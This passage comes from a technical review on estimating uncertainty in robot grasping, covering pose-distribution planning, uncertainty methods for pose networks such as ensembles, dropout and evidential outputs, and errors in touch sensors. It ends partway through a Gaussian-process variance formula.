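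4. The planner simulates every candidate grasp at all 16 poses, under four settings of friction, mass and centre of mass. A grasp's score is the fraction of these 64 simulations in which it succeeds, and the planner chooses the highest.

This planner succeeded in 85.9% of scenes, statistically indistinguishable from the result with the annotated pose. It chose a different grasp from the point-estimate planner in 730 scenes. In 185 of these only its grasp succeeded, and in nine only the point-estimate planner's did. The method helps because many grasps look perfect at a single pose, but some of them fail if the object is a few millimetres away, and simulating 16 poses shows which ones.

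The new planner also runs 16 times as many simulations, which alone could explain the gain. Sarowar and Kim tested this by giving the point-estimate planner the same number of simulations. They also tried a normal distribution with the same variances as the real errors. The table gives success rates for all scenes and for the quarter of scenes in which each planner's score was highest.

| Pose information | All scenes | Most confident quarter |
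|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.791 | 0.902 |
| Point estimate, extra simulation | 0.814 | 0.919 |
| Normal distribution, matched variances | 0.849 | 0.981 |
| Past errors from similar images | 0.859 | 0.988 |
| Annotated pose | 0.856 | 0.984 |

Extra simulation accounts for 0.023 of the total gain of 0.068. The matched normal distribution adds 0.035, and the true shape of the errors adds the last 0.010. Having a spread of roughly the right size therefore contributed more than the shape, which Sarowar and Kim emphasize. The normal distribution captured most of the benefit even though it was badly calibrated for position, with 69% coverage at the 90% level. LM-Grasp is therefore strong evidence for planning with a distribution, but weaker evidence that the distribution has to be precisely calibrated. Choosing the best grasp only requires the scores to be in the right order, whereas enforcing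 a limit on risk requires accurate probabilities.

The larger practical gain comes from knowing when to act. On the quarter of scenes where confidence is highest, using the distribution of past errors cuts the failure rate from 9.8% to 1.2%.

The method also worked in cluttered scenes where objects block each other, though less well. With the same stored errors, success on 1,474 object views rose from 68.3% to 75.0%, compared with 78.4% using the annotated pose. The remaining gap may be due to the stored errors coming from less obstructed images.

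All the grasp outcomes are simulated, and the planner uses the same simulator that is used to evaluate its grasps. The planner's contact model is therefore always correct, which is never true of a real robot. The dataset doesn't include the objects' friction or mass, so Sarowar and Kim assumed plausible ranges. They also gave every method the exact outline of the visible object, which a real system has to estimate. The comparisons between planners are fair, but the success rates do not carry over to physical robots.

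### Soft hardware

The first objection is that building a gripper that tolerates position errors is simpler than measuring uncertainty. *Hybrid Roller-Jamming Gripper for Object Acquisition and Retention Under Pose Uncertainty* (Ren, Gourmelen and Iwata, 2026) describes a gripper with two soft rollers filled mostly with ground coffee. The rollers turn inwards to draw an off-centre object to the middle, and then a vacuum pump stiffens them around it. On a real robot arm with eight test objects, the gripper succeeded in 215 of 216 trials with deliberate position offsets and 597 of 624 with orientation offsets.

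An underactuated hand, which has fewer motors than joints and so adapts to the shape it closes on, can also compensate for poor pose estimates. Joyce and colleagues gave the same estimates to two simulated grippers. With estimates from a network called ZebraPose, a rigid parallel gripper held on to a toy cat in 31% of trials, compared with 77% for an underactuated hand.

But every gripper's tolerance has limits, and those limits are irregular. The gripper in *A Support-Enhanced Granular-Jamming Gripper for RL-based Grasping with Continuum Manipulators* (2026) succeeded in 100% of trials at the best contact position, 80% near the object's centre, and about 50% or less at some other offsets. The size and shape of the tolerated region depended on the object. In Joyce and colleagues' tests, the underactuated hand did worse than the parallel gripper on a toy duck (48% against 58%). Ren and colleagues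 set the closing force and rolling time separately for each object, so their robot still has to identify the object.

The objection still narrows the conclusion. If a gripper tolerates 20 mm of error in every direction and the errors never exceed 10 mm, the planner needs only that upper bound, not precise probabilities. In the jar example, a fingertip ten times softer would reduce the force caused by a 4 mm error from 8 N to 0.8 N. Uncertainty matters again when errors may approach the limit of what the hardware tolerates.

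### Fast feedback

A robot that senses contact can correct its estimate while it moves, so the first estimate need not be good. In *ReTac-ACT* (2026), a policy with vision and touch inserted parts with a clearance of 0.1 mm in 80% of trials, while two baseline policies succeeded in 15% and 0%. Policies can also learn to tolerate noisy poses. The policy in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) trained with 1 cm of position noise per axis and still scored above 60% on the paper's performance measure with 3 cm of noise.

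The best evidence for this objection concerns damage. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared policies that control both force and position with one that controls position alone, adding errors of up to 7.5 mm to the assumed location of a hole. The force-controlling policies broke parts less than half as often, and their breakage rate stayed fairly constant as the position error grew. Insertion success did fall with larger errors, to about 40% at the largest. With good force control, then, a position error may make an attempt fail without causing damage.

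Touch feedback begins only when the finger makes contact, however, and the force of the first impact depends on speed. If the finger approaches the jar at 100 mm/s and the controller reads its force sensor 20 times a second, the finger can travel 5 mm between readings. At 2 N per mm, the force can reach 10 N before the controller responds. With 1,000 readings a second, it can reach only 0.2 N, although a real arm also needs time to brake. A robot can always approach slowly enough for feedback to protect the object, but it must then move slowly wherever the jar might be, and the uncertainty estimate determines how far that is.

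Policies trained with noise also depend on an uncertainty estimate, because developers must choose how much noise to add. The noise they choose may not cover the failures that occur in use. *Play2Perfect* (2026) reports that its assembly policies tolerated more pose noise than they were trained with. The policies failed in 18 of 60 real trials, including some in which the tracking software lost the object completely.

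This objection also narrows the conclusion. When a robot moves slowly under force control, calibrated perception mainly improves speed and success, and does less to prevent damage. It is still necessary for safety when the robot moves fast near fragile things, or when the first touch can cause harm.

### A fixed, generous margin

A simpler alternative is to assume a large error everywhere. This requires only an upper bound on the error, not probabilities, and it works well when a robot arm moves through open space. Near contact, a wide margin makes the robot move slowly over a longer distance. In the jar example, a margin of three true standard deviations is 12 mm, so the finger moves slowly the whole way, which is safe and acceptable if the robot handles only a few jars an hour.

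Choosing the bound is difficult because perception errors vary greatly with distance, material and how much of the object is visible. A margin wide enough for glass wastes time when the robot handles cardboard, but a narrower one may not cover the errors on glass. For the related problem of estimating a robot's motion from the objects it sees, *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation* reports better results with uncertainties predicted for each image than with fixed values. A developer also has to measure errors to know that a margin is wide enough, and the rare large errors that matter most are the hardest to measure.

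Inflating the uncertainty that a probabilistic planner receives is a riskier version of the same idea, because it can lower the computed risk. Suppose a gripper moves down beside a thin glass stem that the model places 10 mm to one side, and it hits the stem if the true distance is under 5 mm. With normal errors, the computed chance of a collision changes with the stated standard deviation as follows:

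| Stated standard deviation | Computed chance of collision |
|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.6% |
| 10 mm | 24% |
| 50 mm | 7.8% |
| 200 mm | 2.0% |

A planner with a 5% limit would reject the motion at 10 mm and accept it at 200 mm, because the wider distribution spreads the probability over so many places that little of it falls in the gripper's path. This effect is called probability dilution.

Serfling and colleagues observed a similar pattern in their most crowded scene. When they inflated only the uncertainty about pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in 95.4% of runs. When they also inflated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, success fell to 67.3%, the predicted risk halved, and the robot drove faster. They attribute this to dilution. However, they inflated the position uncertainty by changing the localization software's settings, which could also have made its position estimates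 worse and caused part of the drop.

Dilution does not affect a fixed distance from obstacles, so the objection holds, but only for robots with both space and time to spare.

### Calibrating only the decision

Critics who raise the last objection agree that probabilities should match frequencies, but deny that this has to happen in perception. A risk limit applies to the probability that an action fails. If that probability is right, it does not matter whether the pose distribution used to compute it was right, or whether one was used at all.

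Joyce and colleagues built a system along these lines. They ran three pose estimators on the same image, used one to guide the grasp, and trained a small network to predict success from the differences between the three estimates, without the pose itself as an input. When trained on all objects together, the network correctly predicted the outcome of 88.8% of grasps with the parallel gripper and 91.3% with the underactuated hand. A simpler rule, thresholding the average disagreement, was correct for 79.7% and 85.8%. These figures measure only yes-or-no predictions, so they do not show whether the network's probabilities are calibrated, but a developer could calibrate them on further trials.

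A predictor of this kind avoids errors from simulating contact. A planner that starts from a distribution over poses has to simulate contact to estimate the chance of failure, and a wrong friction value makes that estimate wrong even if the distribution is perfect.

A success predictor applies only to the actions and equipment that produced its training data. Joyce and colleagues used one fixed grasp per object and gripper, so their network cannot compare alternative grasps. Training on both grippers together also helped less than training on all objects together, which they attribute to the difference between the grippers. A pose distribution is more reusable, because the planner can test any grasp with any gripper against it. In LM-Grasp, even a distribution built from the errors on the other 12 objects raised success to 85.4%. Success predictors are also subject to the optimizer's curse.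 If a planner searches for the grasp with the highest predicted success, a predictor calibrated on ordinary grasps will overrate the grasp the planner picks.

This objection changes the conclusion more than the others do. A risk limit strictly requires only a calibrated probability of failure for the action the planner selects. Calibrated perception is not strictly necessary for that, nor is it sufficient, because the physics model and the search add their own errors. It is still the more practical starting point for a robot that has to choose among many possible actions, provided that developers also check the final probabilities against how often the selected actions fail.

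## How vision models estimate uncertainty about an object's pose

When a pose network outputs only a point estimate, developers can estimate its uncertainty by adding outputs to the network, running several networks on the same image, or measuring past errors. These methods capture different kinds of uncertainty, and some take many times longer to run. Most work on plain numbers such as distances and need changes to handle orientations.

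### Predicting a variance

The simplest method gives the network a second output. For each coordinate, the network predicts a best guess ŷ and a variance σ². Training compares both with the true value y, using the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a normal distribution. Apart from a constant, this loss is

L = ½ [log σ² + (y − ŷ)² / σ²]

The first term grows with the variance, and the second is large when the variance is too small for the error. *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026), which uses this loss to help robots in a formation estimate each other's positions, explains that without the first term, a network could push the loss towards zero by inflating the variances.

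The loss is lowest at the true variance. For a group of similar images, let v be the mean squared error of the network's guesses. The average loss is then ½ [log σ² + v/σ²], and its slope with respect to σ² is

(σ² − v) / (2σ⁴)

The slope is negative when σ² is below v and positive when σ² is above v, so the minimum is at σ² = v. This is why the estimators in the earlier glass jar table with a true standard deviation of 4 mm had the lowest NLL when their stated standard deviation was also 4 mm.

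This method needs only one pass through the network per image, and developers can add it to a network that is already trained. In *Aleatoric Uncertainty from AI-based 6D Object Pose Predictors for Object-relative State Estimation*, the researchers froze a trained pose network and trained only the new variance outputs, which took 10 passes through the data, compared with 50 for the original training.

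A predicted variance captures noise uncertainty. For example, the network can learn that its pose errors are larger for distant or half-hidden objects. The predicted variance captures model uncertainty poorly, because no training example determines what variance the network should output for an unfamiliar object. It can also be too small if the network has nearly memorised its training images, since its errors on those images are smaller than on new ones. Fitting the variance outputs on held-out images avoids this second problem.

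### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. They tend to agree on inputs like the training data and to disagree elsewhere. If network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

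The average variance represents noise uncertainty, and the disagreement between the means represents model uncertainty. Suppose three networks estimate the distance to the glass jar as 6, 10 and 14 mm, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 mm:

average variance = (1 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 4.7 mm²

disagreement = (16 + 0 + 16) / 3 = 10.7 mm²

total variance = 15.3 mm², so the standard deviation is 3.9 mm

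A planner that used only the middle network would work with 2 mm.

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share, such as the offset from a misaligned camera. It can also be a poor measure of error when the networks are too similar. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) tested an ensemble of five networks on a task without images. The rank correlation between the spread of their predictions and the ensemble's actual error was 0.83 when the new data differed strongly from the training data. It was only 0.04 with two milder differences, probably because the five networks had learned nearly the same function.

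Dropout sampling is a less demanding substitute that needs only one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. In dropout sampling, developers leave it on during use, run the same image through the network many times, and treat the spread of the answers as model uncertainty. *Implicit Virtual Leader* uses 30 passes per input. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025), which estimates the pose of a camera, uses 100 passes for the dropout methods in its comparison.

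The spread depends partly on the fraction of units switched off, which the developer chooses, so it need not match the real errors. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier findings that dropout underestimates model uncertainty in practice.

### Evidential outputs

An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. It treats the mean and variance of the normal distribution as uncertain quantities and outputs four numbers: a best guess γ, and three parameters ν, α and β that describe how well the evidence determines the mean and the variance. From these,

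noise variance = β / (α − 1)

model variance = β / [ν(α − 1)]

The parameter ν works like a count of similar training examples, so a larger ν means less model uncertainty.

The likelihood depends on β and ν only through β(1 + 1/ν). With α = 2, the outputs β = 8 and ν = 1 give 8 mm² of noise variance and 8 mm² of model variance, while β = 12.8 and ν = 4 give 12.8 mm² and 3.2 mm². Both pairs add up to 16 mm² and fit the training data equally well, so the data determine the total variance but not how it splits between noise and model uncertainty. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* reports that networks with different estimates of model uncertainty can reach identical training losses, which is a known weakness of this approach.

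The total uncertainty estimate can be wrong as well. On some datasets in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the 90% intervals of a standard evidential network contained the true value in only 41% to 81% of cases. Those datasets describe molecules, so the results are weak evidence of how large the problem would be for images.

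### Rescaling after training

Rescaling is the correction by Levi and colleagues described earlier, which multiplies every stated standard deviation by one factor fitted on held-out data. If the errors are normal, the best factor k satisfies

k² = average of (error² / stated variance)

In the jar example, this is 4²/2² = 4, so k = 2. A more flexible version corrects the quantiles. With a stated standard deviation of 2 mm and a true one of 4 mm, the glass lies below the predicted 90% quantile in only 74% of cases, so the correction relabels that value as the 74% quantile. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this correction as a way to apply calibration methods designed for classification to numeric predictions.

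Rescaling adds almost no running time, but a single factor does not improve the ranking of cases. The method Sarowar and Kim used on LM-Grasp goes further by taking both the size and the shape of the errors from similar past images.

| Method | Uncertainty captured | Networks to train | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | Noise | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | Model, plus noise if each network predicts a variance | 5 | 5 |
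| Dropout sampling | Model, plus noise if the network predicts a variance | 1 | Often 30 to 100 |
| Evidential outputs | Both, with an unreliable split | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaling | Corrects the size of an existing estimate | None | None extra |

*ELLIPSE* (2026), which predicts waypoints for mobile robots, describes dropout and ensembles as too slow for real-time use. The delay matters for a controller that needs 20 estimates a second, but a robot that estimates a pose once before each pick-up usually has time to run a small ensemble.

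### How the methods compare under distribution shift

All these methods learn from past data, so their estimates can become wrong when conditions change. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) compared several of them on finding the position, size and heading of objects around a car, a task close to pose estimation. They used one camera-based detector and one based on lidar, a laser distance sensor. To create a distribution shift, they corrupted the test data with effects such as snow, fog, motion blur and sensor misalignment, each at three levels of severity.

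The miscalibration area measures how well calibrated numeric predictions are. It is the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over all stated levels from 0 to 100%. Zero is perfect, and 50 percentage points is the worst possible. The table shows the miscalibration area for the position of the object's centre.

| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
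|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 6 passes | 35.9 | not tested | 31.6 | not tested |
| Ensemble of 6 | 28.9 | not tested | 23.1 | not tested |
| Predicted variance | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Predicted variance, rescaled for each object class | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| The same, adjusted for familiarity | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Rescaling removed 61% of the miscalibration on normal camera data, 26% on corrupted camera data, and only 17% on corrupted lidar data. The correction was based on held-out errors from good conditions, so it was too small for bad ones.

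The last row shows a partial remedy. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained a second model to measure how closely the detector's internal features resemble those from training, and used the result to widen the variances for unfamiliar inputs. This improved calibration on average but worsened it when the lidar was misaligned with the cameras, where the miscalibration area was 8.9 with the adjustment and 7.6 without it.

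Ensembles and dropout did badly here because each pass produces its own list of detected objects, and the software has to work out which detections belong together. In crowded streets it often merged neighbouring objects. A robot that estimates the pose of one known object doesn't have this problem, so it may not apply to robot grasping.

Ensembles did best in tests on image classification, where their outputs are easy to combine. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that ensembles of separately trained networks had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared, on both clean and heavily corrupted small photographs. Dropout's expected calibration error rose from 0.021 on clean images to 0.251 on corrupted ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also found that calibration worsened as corruption increased, though least for ensembles. Neither test involved poses, so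 ensembles are a reasonable but unproven first choice for a robot in changing conditions.

### Why rotations are different

A program can add and average position errors like ordinary numbers, but rotations wrap around. Headings of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, yet their numerical average is 180°, the opposite direction. Averaging rotation matrices can fail too. If a box may face either of two opposite ways, the entry-by-entry average of the two matrices is not a rotation, and applying it would collapse the box onto a line.

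The usual solution is to describe the error relative to the estimate. A single turn about some axis takes the estimated orientation to the true one. Three numbers describe this turn, as a vector ω that points along the axis and whose length is the angle:

true rotation = (estimated rotation) × exp(ω)

Here exp converts the vector ω into a rotation matrix. The uncertainty estimate is a normal distribution over ω, centred on zero. Combining ω with the three position errors gives a six-by-six covariance matrix for the whole pose.

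These local coordinates work well for errors of a few degrees, where rotations behave almost like ordinary vectors. Swapping the order of two 5° turns about perpendicular axes changes the result by only 0.4°. For two 90° turns, the difference is 120°, so adding large rotation errors like vectors gives badly wrong results.

Large uncertainties are also a problem because angles repeat every 360°. If the error about one axis has a standard deviation of 90°, a normal distribution puts 4.6% of its probability on errors of more than 180° in one direction or the other. These errors give the same orientations as smaller errors in the opposite direction. No normal distribution in these coordinates can represent complete ignorance, in which all orientations are equally likely.

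Some distributions are designed to wrap around, as angles do. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the von Mises distribution, a bell curve on a circle, for an object's heading. The Bingham distribution can be used similarly for rotations in three dimensions. But Jin, Funk and colleagues (2025) point out in *SE(3)-PoseFlow* that such distributions usually have a single peak, and that combining several is slow and can be numerically unstable.

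A distribution with a single peak fits badly when an object is mostly hidden. *Fast Pose Tracking of Rigid Objects with Compact Pose Graph Optimization* (2026) reports that its covariance estimates are overconfident for heavily occluded symmetric objects and for thin objects seen end-on. Errors can also be mostly small with a few very large ones, and an ellipsoid wide enough to cover the large errors would be far too wide for the rest. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* measured how FoundationPose's position estimates changed as more of a stationary object was covered. Most valid estimates stayed within 1.5 cm of the estimate for the uncovered object, but severe occlusion sometimes caused large errors or made FoundationPose lose track of the object.

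### Distributions with several peaks

When a mug's handle is hidden, or a box may face either way, the distribution over poses must be able to have several peaks or a long ridge. One option is a weighted sum of normal distributions, which *Variational Neural Belief Parameterizations for Robust Dexterous Grasping under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2026) uses to represent a belief about pose and contact together. The developer has to choose the number of components in advance, and representing a ridge may take many.

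Implicit-PDF, a 2021 method for rotations, makes no assumption about the shape. Its network takes an image and a candidate rotation R and outputs a score f. The software evaluates the score on a grid of rotations that covers all orientations evenly, and converts the scores into a probability for each grid cell:

probability of cell i = exp f(image, Rᵢ) / Σ exp f(image, Rⱼ)

Training raises the probability of the cell that contains the true rotation. If the training set has many images of mugs with hidden handles, their true rotations spread over an arc, and the network learns to give the whole arc similar scores, even if each image has only one labelled rotation.

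Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of cells to score by eight for rotations and by 64 for full poses. SpyroPose (2023) therefore uses a pyramid of grids for full poses. It scores a coarse grid, splits only the most probable cells into smaller ones, scores those, and repeats. If the software kept 500 cells at each level, every refinement would take 32,000 evaluations, however fine the grid became. If the region containing the true pose scores too low on the coarse grid, the search discards it and cannot recover it at later levels.

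*Corr2Distrib* (2025) starts from matches between points in a colour image and points on the object's 3D model. On a symmetric object, one image point matches several model points. The method derives a different possible rotation from each match, whereas most others treat this ambiguity as a nuisance. It then groups the rotations, computes a full pose from each group, and scores the poses to form a distribution.

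In video, a particle filter can carry the pose distribution from one image to the next as a set of candidate poses called particles. For each new image, the filter moves the particles according to the expected motion, weights each by how well it fits the image, and replaces unlikely particles with copies of likely ones. PoseRBPF (2019) reduces computation by using particles only for position and storing a grid of rotation probabilities with each one. It can therefore keep several possible orientations for a symmetric object until a later image rules some out. Enwerem and colleagues note that a particle filter needs many particles to estimate rare, bad outcomes accurately, which increases computation.

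Newer methods generate samples with diffusion or a related technique called flow matching, both familiar from image generators. The flow-matching network of Jin and colleagues works as follows:

1. In training, the software picks a random pose and draws a path from it to the true pose, with the position moving in a straight line and the orientation turning steadily about one axis.
2. The network receives the colour image, the depth points and a pose somewhere on the path, and learns to predict the velocity along the path.
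3. In use, the software starts from 50 random poses and moves each one along the predicted velocities for a few steps.
4. The 50 end points are samples from the pose distribution. They gather in one place when the image is clear and in several places when it is ambiguous.

On a benchmark of everyday objects, the new method placed 56.3% of its estimates within 5° and 5 cm of the true pose when it took five steps, at 10 images a second. With a single step, it ran three and a half times faster, but only 7.6% of its estimates were that accurate. GenPose, an earlier diffusion method, reached 60.9% at the same threshold. On a benchmark with heavy occlusion, the new method did better, with 35.2% compared with 32.2% for GenPose.

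Jin and colleagues then tested whether the samples help with grasping. A robot arm had to pick up a mug using a program that generates grasps from either a single pose or several sampled poses. When given several, the program averaged its suggestions over them, which favoured grasps from above when the handle could be anywhere. With the handle visible, the robot succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts using a single pose and 10 of 10 using several. With the handle hidden, it succeeded in 6 of 10 using a single pose and 9 of 10 using several. The mechanism is convincing, but with so few attempts, two equally good methods would show a gap at least as large as the one for hidden handles about 30% of the time.

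These samples are not necessarily calibrated. Jin and colleagues describe the uncertainty as calibrated, but they measure accuracy and grasp success, not coverage. For the accuracy results, they keep only the 40% of samples that best fit the depth data, so the kept samples no longer represent the original distribution. Fifty samples can also miss an unlikely pose; one with a 2% probability has a 36% chance of not appearing (0.98⁵⁰).

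### Transparent objects and unknown shapes

When a depth camera views a transparent object, it may return no reading or the distance to the wall behind the object. If there is no reading, a well-trained network can fall back on the colour image and predict a larger variance along the line of sight. If the camera returns the distance to the wall, the input looks normal, and the predicted variance may be small. An ensemble may not help, because all its members receive the same false reading and can make the same mistake. Training on correctly labelled images of transparent objects can help the network learn that depth readings near glass are unreliable.

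When an object's shape is unknown, a planner needs a range of possible shapes as well as a distribution over the object's position and orientation. A camera records only the near side of the object, so the shape of the far side, where one of the robot's fingers may have to go, is a guess. Developers can generate several complete shapes that fit the visible part and test each grasp on all of them.

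### Choosing a view by disagreement

*Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Object Pose Estimation* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used an ensemble of two or three pose networks to estimate uncertainty for robot grasping. The networks differed in architecture or training data so that they would be less likely to share errors. The disagreement between two networks is the average distance between matching points on the object's surface when the object is placed in each predicted pose. For example, if two poses differ only by a 10 mm shift, the disagreement is 10 mm. The uncertainty estimate is the average disagreement over all pairs of networks.

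The networks were trained on synthetic images and tested on real photographs of 28 toy groceries. For the two networks compared, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.55 and 0.50. The correlation was 0.26 and 0.40 for the networks' own confidence scores, and 0.45 and 0.44 for GUAPO, a method that samples possible poses from one network's output and measures their spread. Adding a third network to the ensemble did not improve the correlation.

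In the grasping test, a robot arm photographed a cluttered table from six viewpoints. For each method, it attempted one grasp using the pose from the view with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The robot made five attempts on each of four objects.

| Method for choosing the view | Stable grasp | Object slipped | Missed the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 | 0 |
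| Network's own confidence | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 | 11 |
| GUAPO | 5 of 20 (25%) | 5 | 10 |

The ensemble's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ensemble were no better than the confidence score, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such experiments. But 20 trials are too few to estimate the size of the advantage precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99% for the ensemble and from 15% to 59% for the confidence score, so the true gap could be small or very large. These data are not enough to tell which of the two baselines is better.

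These intervals also assume that the 20 trials are independent, but five attempts on the same ketchup bottle are not, and four objects are a small sample of what a robot might handle. The absence of complete misses is weak evidence of safety, because a method that misses 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of no misses in 20 trials.

Shi and colleagues used disagreement only to rank views, which does not require calibration. A disagreement of 10 mm does not imply a 10 mm error or any particular chance that a grasp will succeed.

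### Predicting whether a grasp will succeed

Joyce and colleagues used disagreement between pose estimates to predict whether a grasp would succeed. Their predictor, described earlier, compares the estimate that guides the grasp with two others.

The researchers took real images of 15 objects from two public datasets, where all three estimators found the object in 3,152 cases. They then simulated a grasp for each estimated pose, because precisely resetting real objects thousands of times would have been impractical. A grasp counted as a success if the object moved less than 5 cm relative to the hand during a 15-second lift. They used 80% of the cases for training and the rest for testing.

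The prediction network is tiny, with 16 units in its largest layer. It takes 12 numbers as input, which describe how the guiding estimate differs from each of the other two, with three numbers for position and three for rotation in each comparison. Keeping these numbers separate preserves the direction of the disagreement, which a single average distance discards. This matters because position errors caused failures more often than rotation errors.

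The table shows how often each method correctly predicted success or failure, averaged over the three choices of guiding estimator. The first row, calculated from the published success rates, is for a rule that always predicts the more common outcome for each object.

| Prediction method | Parallel gripper | Underactuated hand |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the object's usual outcome | about 75% | about 80% |
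| Threshold on average disagreement | 79.7% | 85.8% |
| Separate network for each object | 85.4% | 89.1% |
| One network for all objects | 88.8% | 91.3% |

The threshold, which Joyce and colleagues adapted from the method of Shi and colleagues, improves on prediction from the object's identity alone by only about five percentage points. The network trained on all objects improves on it by 11 to 14 points, so the detailed differences between estimates contain useful information about the current image. Training on all objects probably helps because each object has only about 200 cases.

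The results may be somewhat optimistic. Joyce and colleagues report the version of each network that scored best on the test set, which favours versions that did well on those cases by chance. All the objects in the test set also appeared in training, so the experiment does not show how well the network would predict grasps of a new object.

Failures can also be detected with a single pose estimator. *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (Chan, 2026) uses an estimator that finds several known points on the object in the image and computes a pose from them. The estimator locates each point separately, so the points may not fit together as parts of one rigid object. Chan measures how far each detected point lies from where the estimated pose would place it. The method can also render the object in that pose, run the detector on the rendered image, and compare the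 results. Logistic regression converts these distances into a probability that the rotation error exceeds a chosen limit.

On a dataset with heavily occluded objects, Chan found that this predicted failures better than the detector's confidence or the size of conformal prediction regions around the points. The model needs only a small set of labelled images, but they have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Conformal pose sets also need calibration images from those conditions. Chenni and colleagues found that sets calibrated on synthetic images of a spacecraft missed the true pose too often on real ones.

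## Uncertainty in touch and in the state of contact

Touch sensors can measure what a camera image barely shows, such as grip force. They can be far more accurate than a camera at the point of contact, but they give no information about the rest of the object. Their errors also change as the sensor wears and with how the robot presses.

### What touch sensors measure

A camera-based gel sensor is a soft pad with a light and a small camera behind it. When an object presses into the pad, the camera records how markers in the gel move, or how the shading of a reflective coating changes. Zhou and colleagues describe how software, once calibrated against known shapes and loads, estimates the contact's shape, position and force from these images.

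Pressure sensors respond to force with a change in their electrical properties. Han (2026), in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects*, fits each finger of a gripper with a thin film whose conductivity changes under pressure. The film costs less than five dollars, but it gives only a single reading of the force perpendicular to the finger and does not measure sideways force. Arrays of small pressure sensors can cover large parts of a robot's surface, but at a lower resolution than a gel sensor.

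A force sensor at the wrist measures the total force and torque between the arm and the hand. Rapuano, Orelli and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Reconstruction of Contact Task Frames and Forces for Hybrid Force/Motion Control*, note that such sensors are accurate but combine the forces from everything the hand touches into one reading, and are usually some distance from the contact. A robot without a wrist sensor can estimate external forces from its joint torques, by subtracting the torques a model of the arm predicts from the torques the motors exert. Any error in the arm model, such as a wrong value for joint friction, then looks like a contact force.

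Rapuano and colleagues trained a network on images from a camera inside a soft fingertip. From one image, it estimates two tilt angles, three components of force and how deeply the surface presses into the fingertip. For training data, a robot arm pressed the fingertip against a metal plate 10,000 times while a separate sensor recorded the true force. The network does not estimate where on the plate the fingertip landed or how far it had turned about the line perpendicular to the plate. These quantities do not change the image when the surface is flat and featureless, so more training would not let the network estimate them.

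Many controllers treat touch readings as exact. The controller in *CoorGrasp* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) coordinates the fingers of a hand when an object is slightly out of its expected position. It allows for errors in the object's shape and position, but assumes that the touch sensors measure the location, direction and force of every contact.

### Why the errors are not constant

Soft pads recover slowly, so their readings depend on earlier forces, an effect called hysteresis. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which the force and marker positions kept changing after a probe moved sideways across a gel and stopped. Han's pressure film gave different readings for the same force depending on whether the force was rising or falling.

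The film also has a dead zone, where a light touch produces no change, and it saturates at high loads. Its effective range ends at about 10 N. If 12 N and 20 N produce the same reading, the uncertainty near the top of the range should be large and extend mostly toward higher forces, which a symmetric error bar cannot show.

The shape of the contact also affects the force. In the formula for a sphere pressed into an elastic surface, force grows with the square root of the sphere's radius, so a ball of 20 mm radius exerts twice the force of one of 5 mm radius at the same depth. The larger ball leaves a wider imprint, which a gel sensor can detect but a single pressure reading can't show. When Han pressed a flat surface directly against the film, the reading fell to zero. An elastic pad over the film spread the load and made the readings for flat and line contacts agree, but increased hysteresis.

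Wear and manufacturing differences also shift the readings. Rapuano and colleagues used three fingertip skins, which are consumable parts, while collecting their data. *ACTS* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the individual sensor, the gel and its condition, the lighting and the camera as causes of variation in gel images. Repeated readings do not reveal such a shift, just as they do not reveal a misaligned camera.

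### Three force models and how their uncertainty was tested

Ma and colleagues estimated forces in recordings of people handling objects with gel sensors. They fitted a regression from features of each touch image, such as the contact area, to the perpendicular force. They trained it on data from a machine that pressed the sensors with known loads of 0.07 to 15 N. In cross-validation on 4,709 of these presses, the mean error was 0.318 N and the average percentage error was 6.4%.

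This model outputs a point estimate without a stated uncertainty that could be tested. Ma and colleagues do not assume that it transfers to another sensor, and they could not measure its error during real handling because those recordings do not include the true forces. The average error also doesn't show how error varies with load. If the error were 6.4% at every load, it would be 0.06 N for a 1 N touch and almost 1 N for a 15 N grip. A planner that assumed an error of 0.318 N at every load would then be too cautious with light touches and overconfident with firm ones.

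Han calibrated the pressure film with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value from stored examples similar to the new input. The input is the last five readings, so the model can distinguish a rising force from a falling one. Compared with a reference sensor, the error was about 1 N when the force changed quickly and under 0.5 N in a firm grip. These errors are large for soft objects such as a block of tofu, which tolerated grip forces between about 0.5 and 1.3 N. Part of the error cancels, however, because the robot measured both limits with the same film.

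The Gaussian process also outputs a variance:

variance = k(s, s) − kᵀ (K + σₙ² I)⁻¹ k

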